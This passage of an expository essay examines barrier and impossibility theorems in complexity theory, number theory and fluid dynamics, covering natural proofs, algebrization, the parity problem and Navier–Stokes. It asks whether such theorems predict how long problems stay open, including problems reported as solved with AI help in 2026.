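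A property that was useful against all of them would break a basic tool of cryptography, pseudorandom functions. These come in families. Each function in a family has a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can compute the function with a small circuit. To anyone without the key, the function is supposed to look completely random, even after a study of its whole truth table. Suppose, then, that a property met all three conditions:

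1. Every function in the family has circuits of polynomial size, so by usefulness none of them has the property.
2. A truly random function has the property with probability at least 1/Nᵏ, by largeness.
3. By constructivity, a computer can check any truth table for the property in time polynomial in N.
4. The check therefore distinguishes the two kinds of function, since any function that passes it cannot come from the family.

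A cryptographer can make the key so much longer than n that trying every key takes far longer than any time polynomial in N, even though N is itself exponential in n. With n = 20 and a key of n² = 400 bits, a check that takes N² steps needs about 10¹², while trying every key would take about 10¹²⁰. If the family is as secure as cryptographers believe such families can be, no check this fast should work.

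The natural proofs barrier thus depends on whether sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers can build candidates from problems such as factoring large numbers. Aaronson wrote in 2017 that the best known factoring algorithms take roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for n-bit numbers, which is slow enough for this purpose. He also pointed out that the barrier closely matches the limits of what researchers had proved. They had strong results about circuits with a fixed number of AND and OR layers, which seem too weak to compute pseudorandom functions. The strong results stopped at circuits that also have majority gates, which can compute plausible candidates for pseudorandom functions.

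Why should largeness hold at all, when a proof concerns only one function? Razborov and Rudich gave a neat reason. Many proofs assign each function a complexity score, with a score of at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and a score for "f AND g" or "f OR g" of at most the sum of the scores of f and g. If any function f has a score t, then at least a quarter of all functions have a score of at least t/4. To see why, pick a random function g and write f as

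(g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)),

where XOR means "one or the other but not both". Each of the four pieces, taken alone, is a uniformly random function. If more than three quarters of all functions scored below t/4, each piece would score t/4 or more with a probability below one quarter. Some choice of g would then give four pieces that all score below t/4, and f would score below t. So a score of this type cannot single out 3-SAT as complex without rating a large share of all functions as complex too.

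### How hardness blocks proofs of hardness

Strong pseudorandom functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. If some tasks are hard in the way cryptography requires, then P ≠ NP is true, but natural proofs, the kind researchers were using, cannot establish it in the circuit form they were after.

For some problems, the conflict arises without any unproved assumption. The discrete logarithm problem asks which power of a given number leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime, and much of cryptography relies on its difficulty. A natural proof that this problem takes at least t(n) steps would also give a way to solve it in about 2ᵐ steps, where m is the input size at which t(m) reaches n. If the proof gave t(n) = 2^√n, then m would be (log₂ n)². For inputs of a million bits, the proof would then show, constant factors aside, that the problem takes at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and at most about 2³⁹⁷. Razborov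 and Rudich used this conflict to show that no natural proof can establish that discrete logarithms need circuits of exponential size.

Their theorem does not apply to several kinds of argument, such as diagonalization, which relies on one function's special ability to simulate a whole class of machines. It also does not apply to counting arguments like Shannon's. These use a property that nearly all functions have, but nobody knows a fast way to check for it, and no fast way exists if there are strong pseudorandom functions.

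Monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, also fall outside the theorem, because nobody has found a workable definition of a random monotone function. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network, an NP-complete task. According to Aaronson, this looked like a viable route to P ≠ NP for some months. Then Razborov showed that monotone circuits also do badly at pairing up points in a network. Ordinary algorithms do this in polynomial time, so his method had shown only that circuits without NOT gates are weak.

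An argument could also escape by using a property that very few functions have. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) proves that if the largeness condition is slightly weaker, Razborov and Rudich's reasoning breaks down and useful properties exist. Knowing that they exist is not enough to show that 3-SAT has one. Aaronson suggests looking for special symmetries, by analogy with well-connected networks. Almost all random networks of the right kind are well connected, but to prove that a specific network is, mathematicians usually build one with a great deal of symmetry.

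### Algebrization

Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier but relativizes, while the circuit methods of the 1980s avoid the relativization barrier but are natural. Researchers could reasonably hope that combining the two would avoid both barriers, and in the 1990s they found a combination that did, using a technique called arithmetization.

Arithmetization replaces logical gates with arithmetic. "x AND y" becomes xy, "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and "x OR y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas give the usual results for inputs of 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. The contradiction "x AND NOT x" becomes x(1 − x), which is 0 at both 0 and 1 but −2 at x = 2. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so one can usually catch a false claim about a polynomial by checking it at a random point.

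Around 1990 this idea let a powerful but untrustworthy prover convince a polynomial-time verifier that a formula has no solution. The verifier turns the formula into a polynomial q, working modulo a large prime. The sum of q over all inputs of zeros and ones is the number of solutions, so the prover must show that this sum is 0. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, supposedly the sum of q over all zero-one values of the other variables. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, replaces the first variable with a random number, and asks for a corresponding polynomial in the next variable. After the last round every variable has a random value, and the verifier calculates q at that point without help to check the prover's last polynomial. A prover who has lied will almost certainly fail one of these checks.

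Soon afterwards Adi Shamir extended the method to everything in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. These results do not relativize. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already built an oracle relative to which no such protocol exists for formulas without solutions. The proof fails with such an oracle because the verifier has no arithmetic formula to substitute for the oracle's answers.

In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, asked how far arithmetization could go, and found a third barrier. They gave machines a more generous oracle. Besides answering questions about strings of zeros and ones, it evaluates a polynomial of low degree that agrees with the original oracle on those strings and is also defined for other numbers. The verifier needs nothing more. In the last step of the protocol it asks the extended oracle for the values it cannot calculate, and the proof works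 again. A result algebrizes if it survives this change. (In the original definition only one of the two classes under comparison gets the extended oracle, an asymmetry that later versions removed.)

The definition covers IP = PSPACE and its counterpart with two provers, as well as several circuit results that had avoided both earlier barriers. One of these results shows that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a randomized verifier can check in exponential time. Proving the same for verifiers that use no randomness would require a technique that does not algebrize. Under standard conjectures the two classes of problems are the same, but the known methods work only for the version with randomness.

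These methods also cannot settle P versus NP. To exclude proofs of P ≠ NP, Aaronson and Wigderson reuse an oracle for the hardest questions in PSPACE. A computer can evaluate the oracle's simplest polynomial extension with polynomial memory, so P and NP again both become PSPACE. Excluding proofs of P = NP is harder, because the extension might help a program find a hidden string. They show that after a program has asked for t values, at least 2ⁿ − t strings could still be the hidden one, because for each of them a suitable polynomial is zero at every point the program has checked.

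They also tested two obvious ways around the barrier, repeating the arithmetization any fixed number of times and replacing numbers with matrices of moderate size. Neither makes a proof of P ≠ NP possible. In their view, arithmetization ignores too much. It turns a short formula into a polynomial, then uses only the fact that the polynomial has low degree. Yet the polynomial's values at a polynomial number of random points would usually contain enough information to recover an equivalent formula, though perhaps not quickly.

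Like relativization, the algebrization barrier does not depend on any unproved conjecture. It rules out arithmetization, alone or combined with relativizing arguments. Aaronson and Wigderson describe their results as "comparatively silent" about other non-relativizing techniques. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved a limited circuit result using an approach that none of the three barriers rules out.

### When the warnings came

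| Barrier | First presented | Years after 1971 | Methods it excludes | When those methods came into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization | 1975 | 4 | Diagonalization and simulation | 1930s, for running times 1960s |
| Natural proofs | 1994 | 23 | Most circuit arguments | Mainly 1980s |
| Algebrization | 2008 | 37 | Arithmetization | About 1990 |

Only relativization came early enough to warn people about the problem as a whole. The journal received the relativization paper in July 1973, about two years after Cook's, and several other researchers had independently found parts of the result. According to the blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2006), computer scientists had begun trying to prove P = NP or P ≠ NP as soon as the question became popular, and the theorem showed that most of their approaches could not work. This was one reason researchers turned to circuits.

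This result was possible so early because the methods it excludes were older than the question. Logicians had used diagonalization for decades, and its main features were well understood. Razborov and Rudich needed a collection of successful proofs to generalise from, and in 1973 hardly any existed. Even their case for constructivity is, by their own account, empirical, because it rests on the fact that nearly all the properties mathematicians use in this area happen to be checkable in the time they allow.

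Finding the common pattern was also difficult. One of the best circuit results of the 1980s, by Roman Smolensky, uses the property that no polynomial of low degree comes close to the function, but nobody knew a fast way to check for this property. Razborov and Rudich had to construct from his proof a related property that a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. They also needed the theory of pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers developed only in the 1980s.

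The natural proofs barrier mostly explained a standstill that people had already noticed. The last of the big successes it covers dates from 1987, seven years before the barrier was published. An earlier warning might have been possible, since Aaronson writes that Sipser and perhaps a few others apparently knew of the barrier in the 1980s, but nobody published it. Someone judging the problem in 1985 from the published record would have seen one barrier, a promising way around it and a series of new theorems, so the problem would have looked easier than it had in 1975.

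Researchers had long known that P versus NP was hard when algebrization was introduced in 2008. Algebrization was more timely in showing the limits of combining arithmetization with diagonalization, because the first circuit results to use that combination were only about ten years old and researchers were still extending them.

If researchers have only just begun to find methods that make progress on a problem, the absence of barrier theorems is poor evidence that the problem is easy. There may not yet be an established set of methods whose limits a theorem could describe.

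### What a barrier is evidence of

A barrier theorem gives no reason to doubt the statement that people are trying to prove. The relativization and algebrization barriers rule out certain kinds of proof for both P = NP and P ≠ NP, so they cannot favour either answer. The natural proofs barrier even depends on an assumption that implies P ≠ NP.

A barrier also does not show that a statement is unprovable. The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani wrote down a list of axioms, basic facts about complexity classes, that captures what relativizing arguments can use, and showed that P ≠ NP does not follow from it. This resembles Gödel's theorems, but the axioms are deliberately much weaker than those of ordinary mathematics. Aaronson concludes that the barriers reveal weaknesses in certain techniques, not in the foundations of mathematics.

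A barrier gives researchers a test they can apply before they spend years on an idea. Razborov and Rudich recommend checking whether a proposed property is natural, just as people already checked whether an argument relativizes. An idea that fails the test needs a new ingredient, while one that passes avoids only this particular objection.

The theorems do not show how long it will take to find a new ingredient. In the late 1980s, Fortnow and Sipser built an oracle that ruled out any relativizing proof that a prover can convince a verifier that a formula has no solution. Arithmetization overcame this obstacle around 1990. The oracles of 1975 are the same kind of obstacle, but P versus NP was still open half a century later. Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that most researchers believed a solution was far off because the barriers mean that a proof must be radically different from anything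 used before. That inference also assumes that radically different methods take a long time to find.

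## Do problems behind a barrier last longer?

Researchers have now solved several problems that were behind a barrier theorem. The solutions came between two months and almost half a century after the barrier appeared. The successful proofs had to avoid the methods that the theorems excluded, so we learn little from the fact that they did. It is more informative to ask whether the barrier also suggested the method that worked.

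### Two results in complexity theory

Fortnow and Sipser published their oracle against protocols for proving that a formula has no solution in 1988. By the end of 1989 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found such a protocol, so Fortnow had helped to overcome his own obstacle in under two years. Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE followed within weeks. The idea of turning formulas into polynomials came largely from work on checking whether a program computes the permanent correctly, and nothing in the oracle had suggested it.

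Ryan Williams's theorem of 2011 took longer. It concerns circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can also count modulo a fixed number, for example by testing whether the number of incoming ones is divisible by 6. Smolensky's 1987 method works when that number is prime. For 6, nobody could show that such circuits of polynomial size fail on even one problem in NEXP, the enormous class of questions whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Williams showed that they do fail:

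1. He found an algorithm that decides whether such a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1. It beats trying all 2ⁿ inputs by more than any polynomial factor.
2. Suppose that small circuits of this kind could solve everything in NEXP. By an earlier theorem, every exponentially long proof would then have a compressed form, a small circuit that outputs any requested bit of it.
3. A machine could guess the compressed form and use the fast algorithm to check the whole proof in less time than it takes to read it.
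4. Every problem that a guessing machine can solve in 2ⁿ steps would then need noticeably fewer, which diagonalization had already shown to be false.

This proof avoids the barriers. Diagonalization keeps it from being natural, and the fast algorithm depends on the inner structure of the circuits, which an oracle would hide. The proof came 17 years after Razborov and Rudich presented their barrier, and its conclusion is weak because NEXP is far larger than NP.

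### The parity problem

Number theory has an older barrier. A sieve estimates how many primes a set contains from how many of its members are divisible by 2, 3, 6 and so on. In 1949 Atle Selberg explained why this cannot work without further information.

We can make a new collection from the whole numbers up to some large limit by counting twice each number that has an odd number of prime factors and dropping the rest. The new collection has almost exactly as many multiples of each small number as the original, but it contains every prime twice. A third collection, which keeps only the numbers with an even number of prime factors and counts each of them twice, also has nearly the same counts of multiples. It contains no primes, because a prime has one prime factor. A sieve that uses only these counts must give the same limits on the number of primes for all three collections. Its lower limit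 is therefore useless, and its upper limit is at least twice the true figure.

The parity problem predicts how far a pure sieve can go. In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 has at most two prime factors. Reducing "at most two" to "one" would prove the twin prime conjecture, but because of the parity problem this can't be done with a sieve alone.

John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got around the problem in 1997, when they proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴, such as 41 = 5² + 2⁴ and 97 = 9² + 2⁴. Fewer than 3% of the numbers up to a million have this form. The proof adds to the sieve an estimate showing that these numbers are about equally likely to have an odd or an even number of prime factors. To get this estimate, they factorized a² + b⁴ as (a + b²i)(a − b²i), where i is the square root of −1, and bounded certain sums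 over products of two fairly large factors.

The barrier correctly showed which ingredient was missing, but the solution still took 48 years. Mathematicians already had a starting point, because Ivan Vinogradov had used sums over products of this general type in 1937, twelve years before Selberg described the problem. Making these sums work for such a thin set took most of the time.

### The permanent

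Valiant's conjecture, posed by Leslie Valiant in 1979 and also known as VP ≠ VNP, states that no algebraic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent. VP contains the families of polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute. VNP contains sums of exponentially many such terms, including the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the determinant can be computed without adding them all because terms with plus and minus signs cancel. The best known method for the permanent of an n × n matrix takes about 2ⁿ steps.

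One way to compute a permanent is to write it as the determinant of a larger matrix. At size 2, changing one sign is enough: the permanent of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed an approach, called geometric complexity theory, to the question of how fast the larger matrix has to grow as the original does. The permanent and the determinant each have characteristic symmetries, and they planned to find a pattern of symmetry that proves the larger matrix cannot stay small. Hardly any functions have such symmetries, so the approach seemed able to avoid the natural proofs barrier.

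The programme soon had a barrier of its own. In its simplest version, researchers looked for a pattern that occurs for the permanent but never for the determinant. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such pattern can give a lower bound that grows faster than every polynomial. Researchers could still compare how often each pattern occurs, but that is much harder to calculate. A year later another group showed that "rank methods", which account for almost all known lower bounds for algebraic circuits, also have severe limits.

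The proofs of 23 November 2026 use none of the geometric machinery. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the n × n permanent needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates, and OpenAI's gives a bound of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω means "at least some constant times". Since nᵏ equals exp(k log n), both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, though they stay far below 2ⁿ. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, Anthropic's bound would exceed n¹⁰ only for matrices with more than about 10⁴³⁴ rows, and OpenAI's only beyond about 10⁴³⁴³. An earlier OpenAI result gave a bound of only about n² log log n gates, barely more than the n² entries of the matrix.

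According to Aaronson, both proofs appear to start with a difficult "compression" or "shortening" step and finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". He thinks the diagonalization lets the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. He could not yet explain how they get past an algebraic counterpart of relativization, and one of his readers asked whether such a barrier exists. The bounds also imply that the larger matrix in Mulmuley's question must have at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) rows.

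The methods that the barriers ruled out did fail, but geometric complexity theory, the programme researchers had designed to avoid the barriers, contributed nothing to the solution. Its progress would therefore have been a poor basis for estimating, in 2010, how much longer the problem would stay open.

### Matrix multiplication

The question of how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices had barriers on both sides. The usual method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, about 2.81. The best possible exponent, called ω, is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers were confident that it was exactly 2.

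From 1987 on, nearly all the records came from the "laser method". It starts from an algebraic identity that computes many small, overlapping matrix products at once, then removes terms until the remaining products are separate. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used it to reach an exponent of 2.3755. By 2024 the record was 2.3713, a drop of about 0.004 in 37 years. François Le Gall, who held the record for a time, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain.

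Part of the reason had been known since 2014, when Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall proved that the exact approach behind the records could not get below 2.3725, and that a wide class of variations could not get below 2.3078. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record, 2.37286, as "the end of the line" for the method. Two years later Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou used a new technique to get past the 2.3725 limit, reaching 2.3719. By then other theorems had shown that even the most general use of Coppersmith and Winograd's identity could not get below about 2.168.

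On 6 October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. Since this is below 2.3078, the algorithm cannot belong to the class that the 2014 theorem covers. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the new exponent reduces the number of steps from about three billion with the 2024 exponent to one billion.

Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. This changes the meaning of the earlier barriers, which had looked like obstacles to reaching 2. The laser method and its variations failed to reach 2 partly because no method can. The limit at 2.168 was not an obstacle at all, because it is below the true value of ω.

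The lower bound had its own barrier. Before November, the best results showed only that matrix multiplication needs a small constant times n² multiplications, which is compatible with ω = 2. A 2017 theorem implied that rank methods could never prove a bound above 8n². OpenAI's proof, which came nine years later, must therefore use a different method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

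OpenAI released a similar result on the same evening. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, turns N numbers into N others, and since the 1960s the standard algorithm has taken about N log N steps. OpenAI proved that the number of linear gates (gates that only add and rescale) needed is N(log N)^(1/2), up to a small correction in the exponent. Valiant had suggested in 1977 proving lower bounds of this sort by showing that the Fourier matrix is "rigid", meaning that changing a few entries cannot greatly simplify it. Zeev Dvir and Allen Liu showed in 2019 that it is not rigid, which ruled out that approach seven years before OpenAI settled the question with another.

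### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem about them is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point after a finite time, called blow-up. Energy is the obvious tool for proving that flows stay smooth, since friction can only reduce the total. But if a flow satisfies the equations, so does a copy that is a thousand times smaller and moves a thousand times faster, and the copy has only a thousandth of the energy. A limit on energy therefore does not prevent ever more violent motion in ever smaller regions.

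Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, proved a theorem that makes this difficulty precise. He replaced the part of the equations that describes how the fluid carries itself along with an averaged version. The new equation has the same energy law and satisfies essentially all the same upper estimates, yet some of its solutions blow up. A proof that solutions of the real equations stay smooth therefore can't use only the energy law and those estimates, because it would also apply to the averaged equation.

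This barrier applies only to proofs that flows stay smooth. It even gives some encouragement to attempts to prove blow-up, because solutions to a closely related equation do blow up. The oracle results for P versus NP don't similarly suggest which answer is right. Tao also suggested a way to produce blow-up in the true equations, by arranging a fluid into a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself.

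AI systems produced two different blow-up results in 2026. The first allows an external force. For several years Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing a method that builds a solution in stages. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that each stage adds a correction that varies more rapidly in space than the one before. The corrections make the flow more and more singular, while the force needed to produce them stays smooth. On 7 September Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used a variant of this method, with extensive AI assistance, to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

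OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem a day later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, which was released with a check in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as about 90 years old. The proof of blow-up uses a smooth external force, which the official problem statement allows, so it settles the prize problem as written. But most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

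On 17 September three mathematicians posted a theorem showing that OpenAI's method cannot answer that question, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Howlett concluded in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American) that only a completely new idea could answer it.

The gap closed 64 days after the theorem appeared. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the equations can blow up without any force, also with a Lean formalization. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, rightly calls this result stronger than OpenAI's, since a force of zero is also a smooth force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the approach as one of the expected paths. A computer constructs an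 approximate flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by. The copying resembles Tao's 2014 proposal, but the proof doesn't need the machine made of fluid that he proposed.

The September theorem was correct, and it was useful to anyone who had hoped to extend the forced construction. It was a poor predictor of how much longer the problem would stay open, because researchers already had another approach to which the theorem did not apply.

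### Comparing the waits

| Problem | Barrier | Solved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force | Limits of the forced method, September 2026 | November 2026 | 2 months |
| Protocols for formulas without solutions | Oracle, 1988 | 1989 | Under 2 years |
| Lower bound for the Fourier transform | Fourier matrix not rigid, 2019 | 2026 | 7 years |
| Matrix exponent above 2 | Limits of rank methods, 2017 | 2026 | 9 years |
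| Permanent (VP ≠ VNP) | No simple symmetry patterns, 2016 | 2026 | 10 years |
| Matrix exponent below 2.3078 | Limits of the laser method, 2014 | 2026 | 12 years |
| Whether Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth | Averaged equation, 2014 | 2026 | 12 years |
| Circuits that count modulo 6, against NEXP | Natural proofs, 1994 | 2011 | 17 years |
| Primes of the form a² + b⁴ | Parity problem, 1949 | 1997 | 48 years |
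| P versus NP | Relativization, 1975 | Open | 51 years so far |

The table contains less information than ten independent cases would. Six of the waits ended within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, when much stronger AI systems reached many open problems at once. For those six, the length of the wait depends almost entirely on when somebody proved the barrier. If the theorem on rank methods had appeared in 1990, the wait would have been 36 years, though the problem would have been just as hard. Navier–Stokes and matrix multiplication also take up two rows each.

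The little evidence on problems without barriers does not support treating a barrier as a sign of hardness. The Jacobian conjecture had no well-known barrier theorem, yet it stayed open for 87 years after Keller posed his version. On the day that Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs about the permanent, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson says this had been a huge open problem for decades, although the best earlier algorithm was already extremely close to linear time. The main ideas came from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. AI solved problems with and without barriers in the same few months.

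The selection is also biased against unsolved problems with barriers, because these are famous cases and most were chosen because somebody solved them. Complexity theory offers a better sample. In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists built oracles for many questions about pairs of complexity classes. One could list every question that had oracles with opposite answers in, say, 1988, and check how many have been settled since and when. One could then compare them with questions of the same age for which nobody had found such oracles. This would still cover only one field and one kind of barrier, but it would include the problems that remain unsolved.

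Even without such a study, the cases differ in which approaches the barrier left open, and that difference seems more useful than the average wait. The barriers that were overcome fastest each covered one approach when another was already available or nearly so: arithmetization in 1989 and the self-copying flows in 2026. The parity problem lasted for decades because it covered everything sieves could do, and the ingredient that could get past it was very hard to apply. So when a new barrier appears, it makes sense to ask which serious approaches it leaves open and how far those have got. Specialists could have answered this for Navier–Stokes in September 2026. Ten days before the theorem, Tao had written that mathematicians widely expected blow-up to be possible without a force.

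### P versus NP in late 2026

P versus NP was still open when Aaronson wrote on 25 November 2026, and its oldest barrier had by then outlasted all the others in the table. The proofs about the permanent do not settle it, although the two questions are closely related. An algebraic circuit must produce the right polynomial for any input numbers, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, while an ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way and so has many more possible shortcuts.

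Experts disagree about how much closer the proofs have brought a solution to P versus NP. In 张's (2026) report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Tom Gur of Cambridge says that the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, but that how widely they apply needs further study. Varun Kanade of Oxford says that P versus NP still requires new methods. The barriers support Kanade at least in part. Diagonalization by itself relativizes, so for the new approach to work on P versus NP, its compression step must use some property of computation that fails when machines have an oracle.

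Aaronson's view of how soon P ≠ NP might be proved changed within a day. On 24 November he had no idea whether it would take a day or more than a year. The next day, after the lower bound for matrix multiplication, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". His confidence that P ≠ NP is true had moved by only a point or two, and nobody had refuted any of the three barriers. He changed his view of the remaining time because lower bounds he had considered about as difficult as P ≠ NP had suddenly been proved.

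## Does a proof of impossibility or intractability settle the practical question?

Impossibility theorems are limited as signals of hardness because the famous ones came late and because solutions that such theorems don't exclude would often serve people's purposes. They should otherwise be the strongest signal, since they exclude every solution of a stated kind, which barrier theorems don't.

### When impossibility theorems arrive

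| Goal | Posed | Record before the proof | Impossibility proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square the circle with compass and straightedge | 5th century BC | Two millennia of failed constructions | Lindemann, 1882 |
| Trisect any angle with the same tools | 5th century BC | Success only with other tools | Wantzel, 1837 |
| Derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms | About 300 BC | Supposed proofs that assumed something equivalent | Beltrami, 1868 |
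| Solve every fifth-degree equation by a formula with roots | 16th century | Methods for lower degrees broke down at five | Abel, 1824 |
| Settle the continuum hypothesis from the usual axioms | 1878 | Cantor and Hilbert both failed | Gödel, 1938, and Cohen, 1963 |
| Find an algorithm that tells whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions (Hilbert's tenth problem) | 1900 | Algorithms for special cases only | Matiyasevich, 1970 |

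The continuum hypothesis is Georg Cantor's conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either.

These proofs took so long partly because an impossibility proof needs an exact description of everything a solver may do. Hilbert asked for an algorithm in 1900, but nobody had a precise definition of "algorithm" until 1936. Once such a description exists, the proof can be short, as Pierre Wantzel's is for trisecting angles. Drawing lines and circles amounts to solving linear and quadratic equations, so each step introduces at most one new square root. Starting from a length of 1, these steps can therefore produce only lengths that solve an irreducible equation whose degree is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and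 so on). Trisecting an angle of 60° requires a length equal to the cosine of 20°, which satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. This equation is irreducible and has degree 3, so no sequence of steps can produce that length.

The Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would stop examining attempts to square the circle, 107 years before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the task impossible. It also refused angle trisections, duplications of the cube and perpetual motion machines. The mathematician Condorcet explained that in more than seventy years nobody who had sent in a solution had understood the problem, and that their methods could not have solved it even if it were solvable.

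Repeated failure thus persuaded the Academy long before anyone had proved impossibility. Its decision was right, but the evidence was weak, because incompetent attempts fail whether or not a solution exists. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that compass and straightedge are enough to construct a regular 17-sided polygon. Nobody had added to Euclid's list of constructible polygons for some 2,000 years, so someone judging by that record in 1775 might well have ruled out the 17-sided polygon too.

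The evidence about fifth-degree equations was better. Joseph-Louis Lagrange found around 1770 that the known methods solve equations of degree three and four by reducing them to equations of degree two and three. For degree five, the same approach leads to an equation of degree six, which is harder than the original. This explanation for the failed attempts came 54 years before Niels Henrik Abel's proof.

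The theorems made little difference to people who only needed a number. Compass and straightedge can construct a square with an area of 355/113 times the squared radius of a circle. For a circle with a radius of one kilometre, each side is less than a tenth of a millimetre too long. Archimedes trisected angles by putting two marks on his straightedge. No formula using only arithmetic and roots solves x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, but a few rounds of Newton's method give its real solution, 1.1673…, to as many digits as anyone wants.

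### Agreement between computers

Modern theorems about computing can also leave room for practical solutions. Consensus is the task of getting several computers to agree on one value, for example on which of two bank transactions came first. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. A guarantee here means that the working computers never decide differently and that all of them eventually decide. (The protocol must also allow either value to win, since otherwise the computers could always pick the same one.)

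The computers cannot tell whether another computer has crashed or is just slow. The proof starts from a state in which either value could still be chosen. It then shows that delaying a single message can always lead to another such state, so the computers may run forever without deciding.

In the late 1980s Leslie Lamport thought that colleagues were trying to build a file system with impossible guarantees. He set out to prove this and instead discovered an algorithm, Paxos, which works roughly like this:

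1. A computer that wants to propose a value picks a number higher than any it has seen and asks the others to ignore proposals with lower numbers.
2. Those that agree report any value they have already accepted. Once a majority has replied, the proposer must take over the reported value with the highest number, and may use its own only if nobody reports one.
3. The proposer asks the others to accept this value, which becomes final when a majority has done so.

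Any two majorities have at least one computer in common, so a later proposer always learns of a value that is already final. Paxos therefore never produces two different decisions, however slow the network is. But two proposers can keep overriding each other's proposals indefinitely, as the theorem implies. Real systems usually avoid this by electing one leader and replacing it if it goes too long without responding.

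Designers of practical systems gave up the guarantee of finishing under every possible pattern of delays. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had already written that their result did not make consensus unsolvable in practice, and had suggested more realistic assumptions about timing and weaker requirements, such as finishing with probability one.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a much simplified model, the chain is a string of two letters, H for amino acids that avoid water and P for the rest, that must lie on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that are next to each other on the grid but not in the chain. In 1998 two teams proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, one for flat grids and the other for three-dimensional ones. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best fold for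 every string.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures in a blind test with a typical error of about one ångström along the backbone, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, using the sequences of related proteins and what it learned from a large database of known structures. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about finding the best fold of an arbitrary string.

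Natural proteins are also a special class, because evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. A chain that took exponentially long to find its best fold would be useless to a cell. AlphaFold depends on evolutionary data, so its accuracy drops when a protein has few known relatives. Practical structure prediction doesn't have to handle arbitrary chains or find a provably optimal fold.

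### Perceptrons

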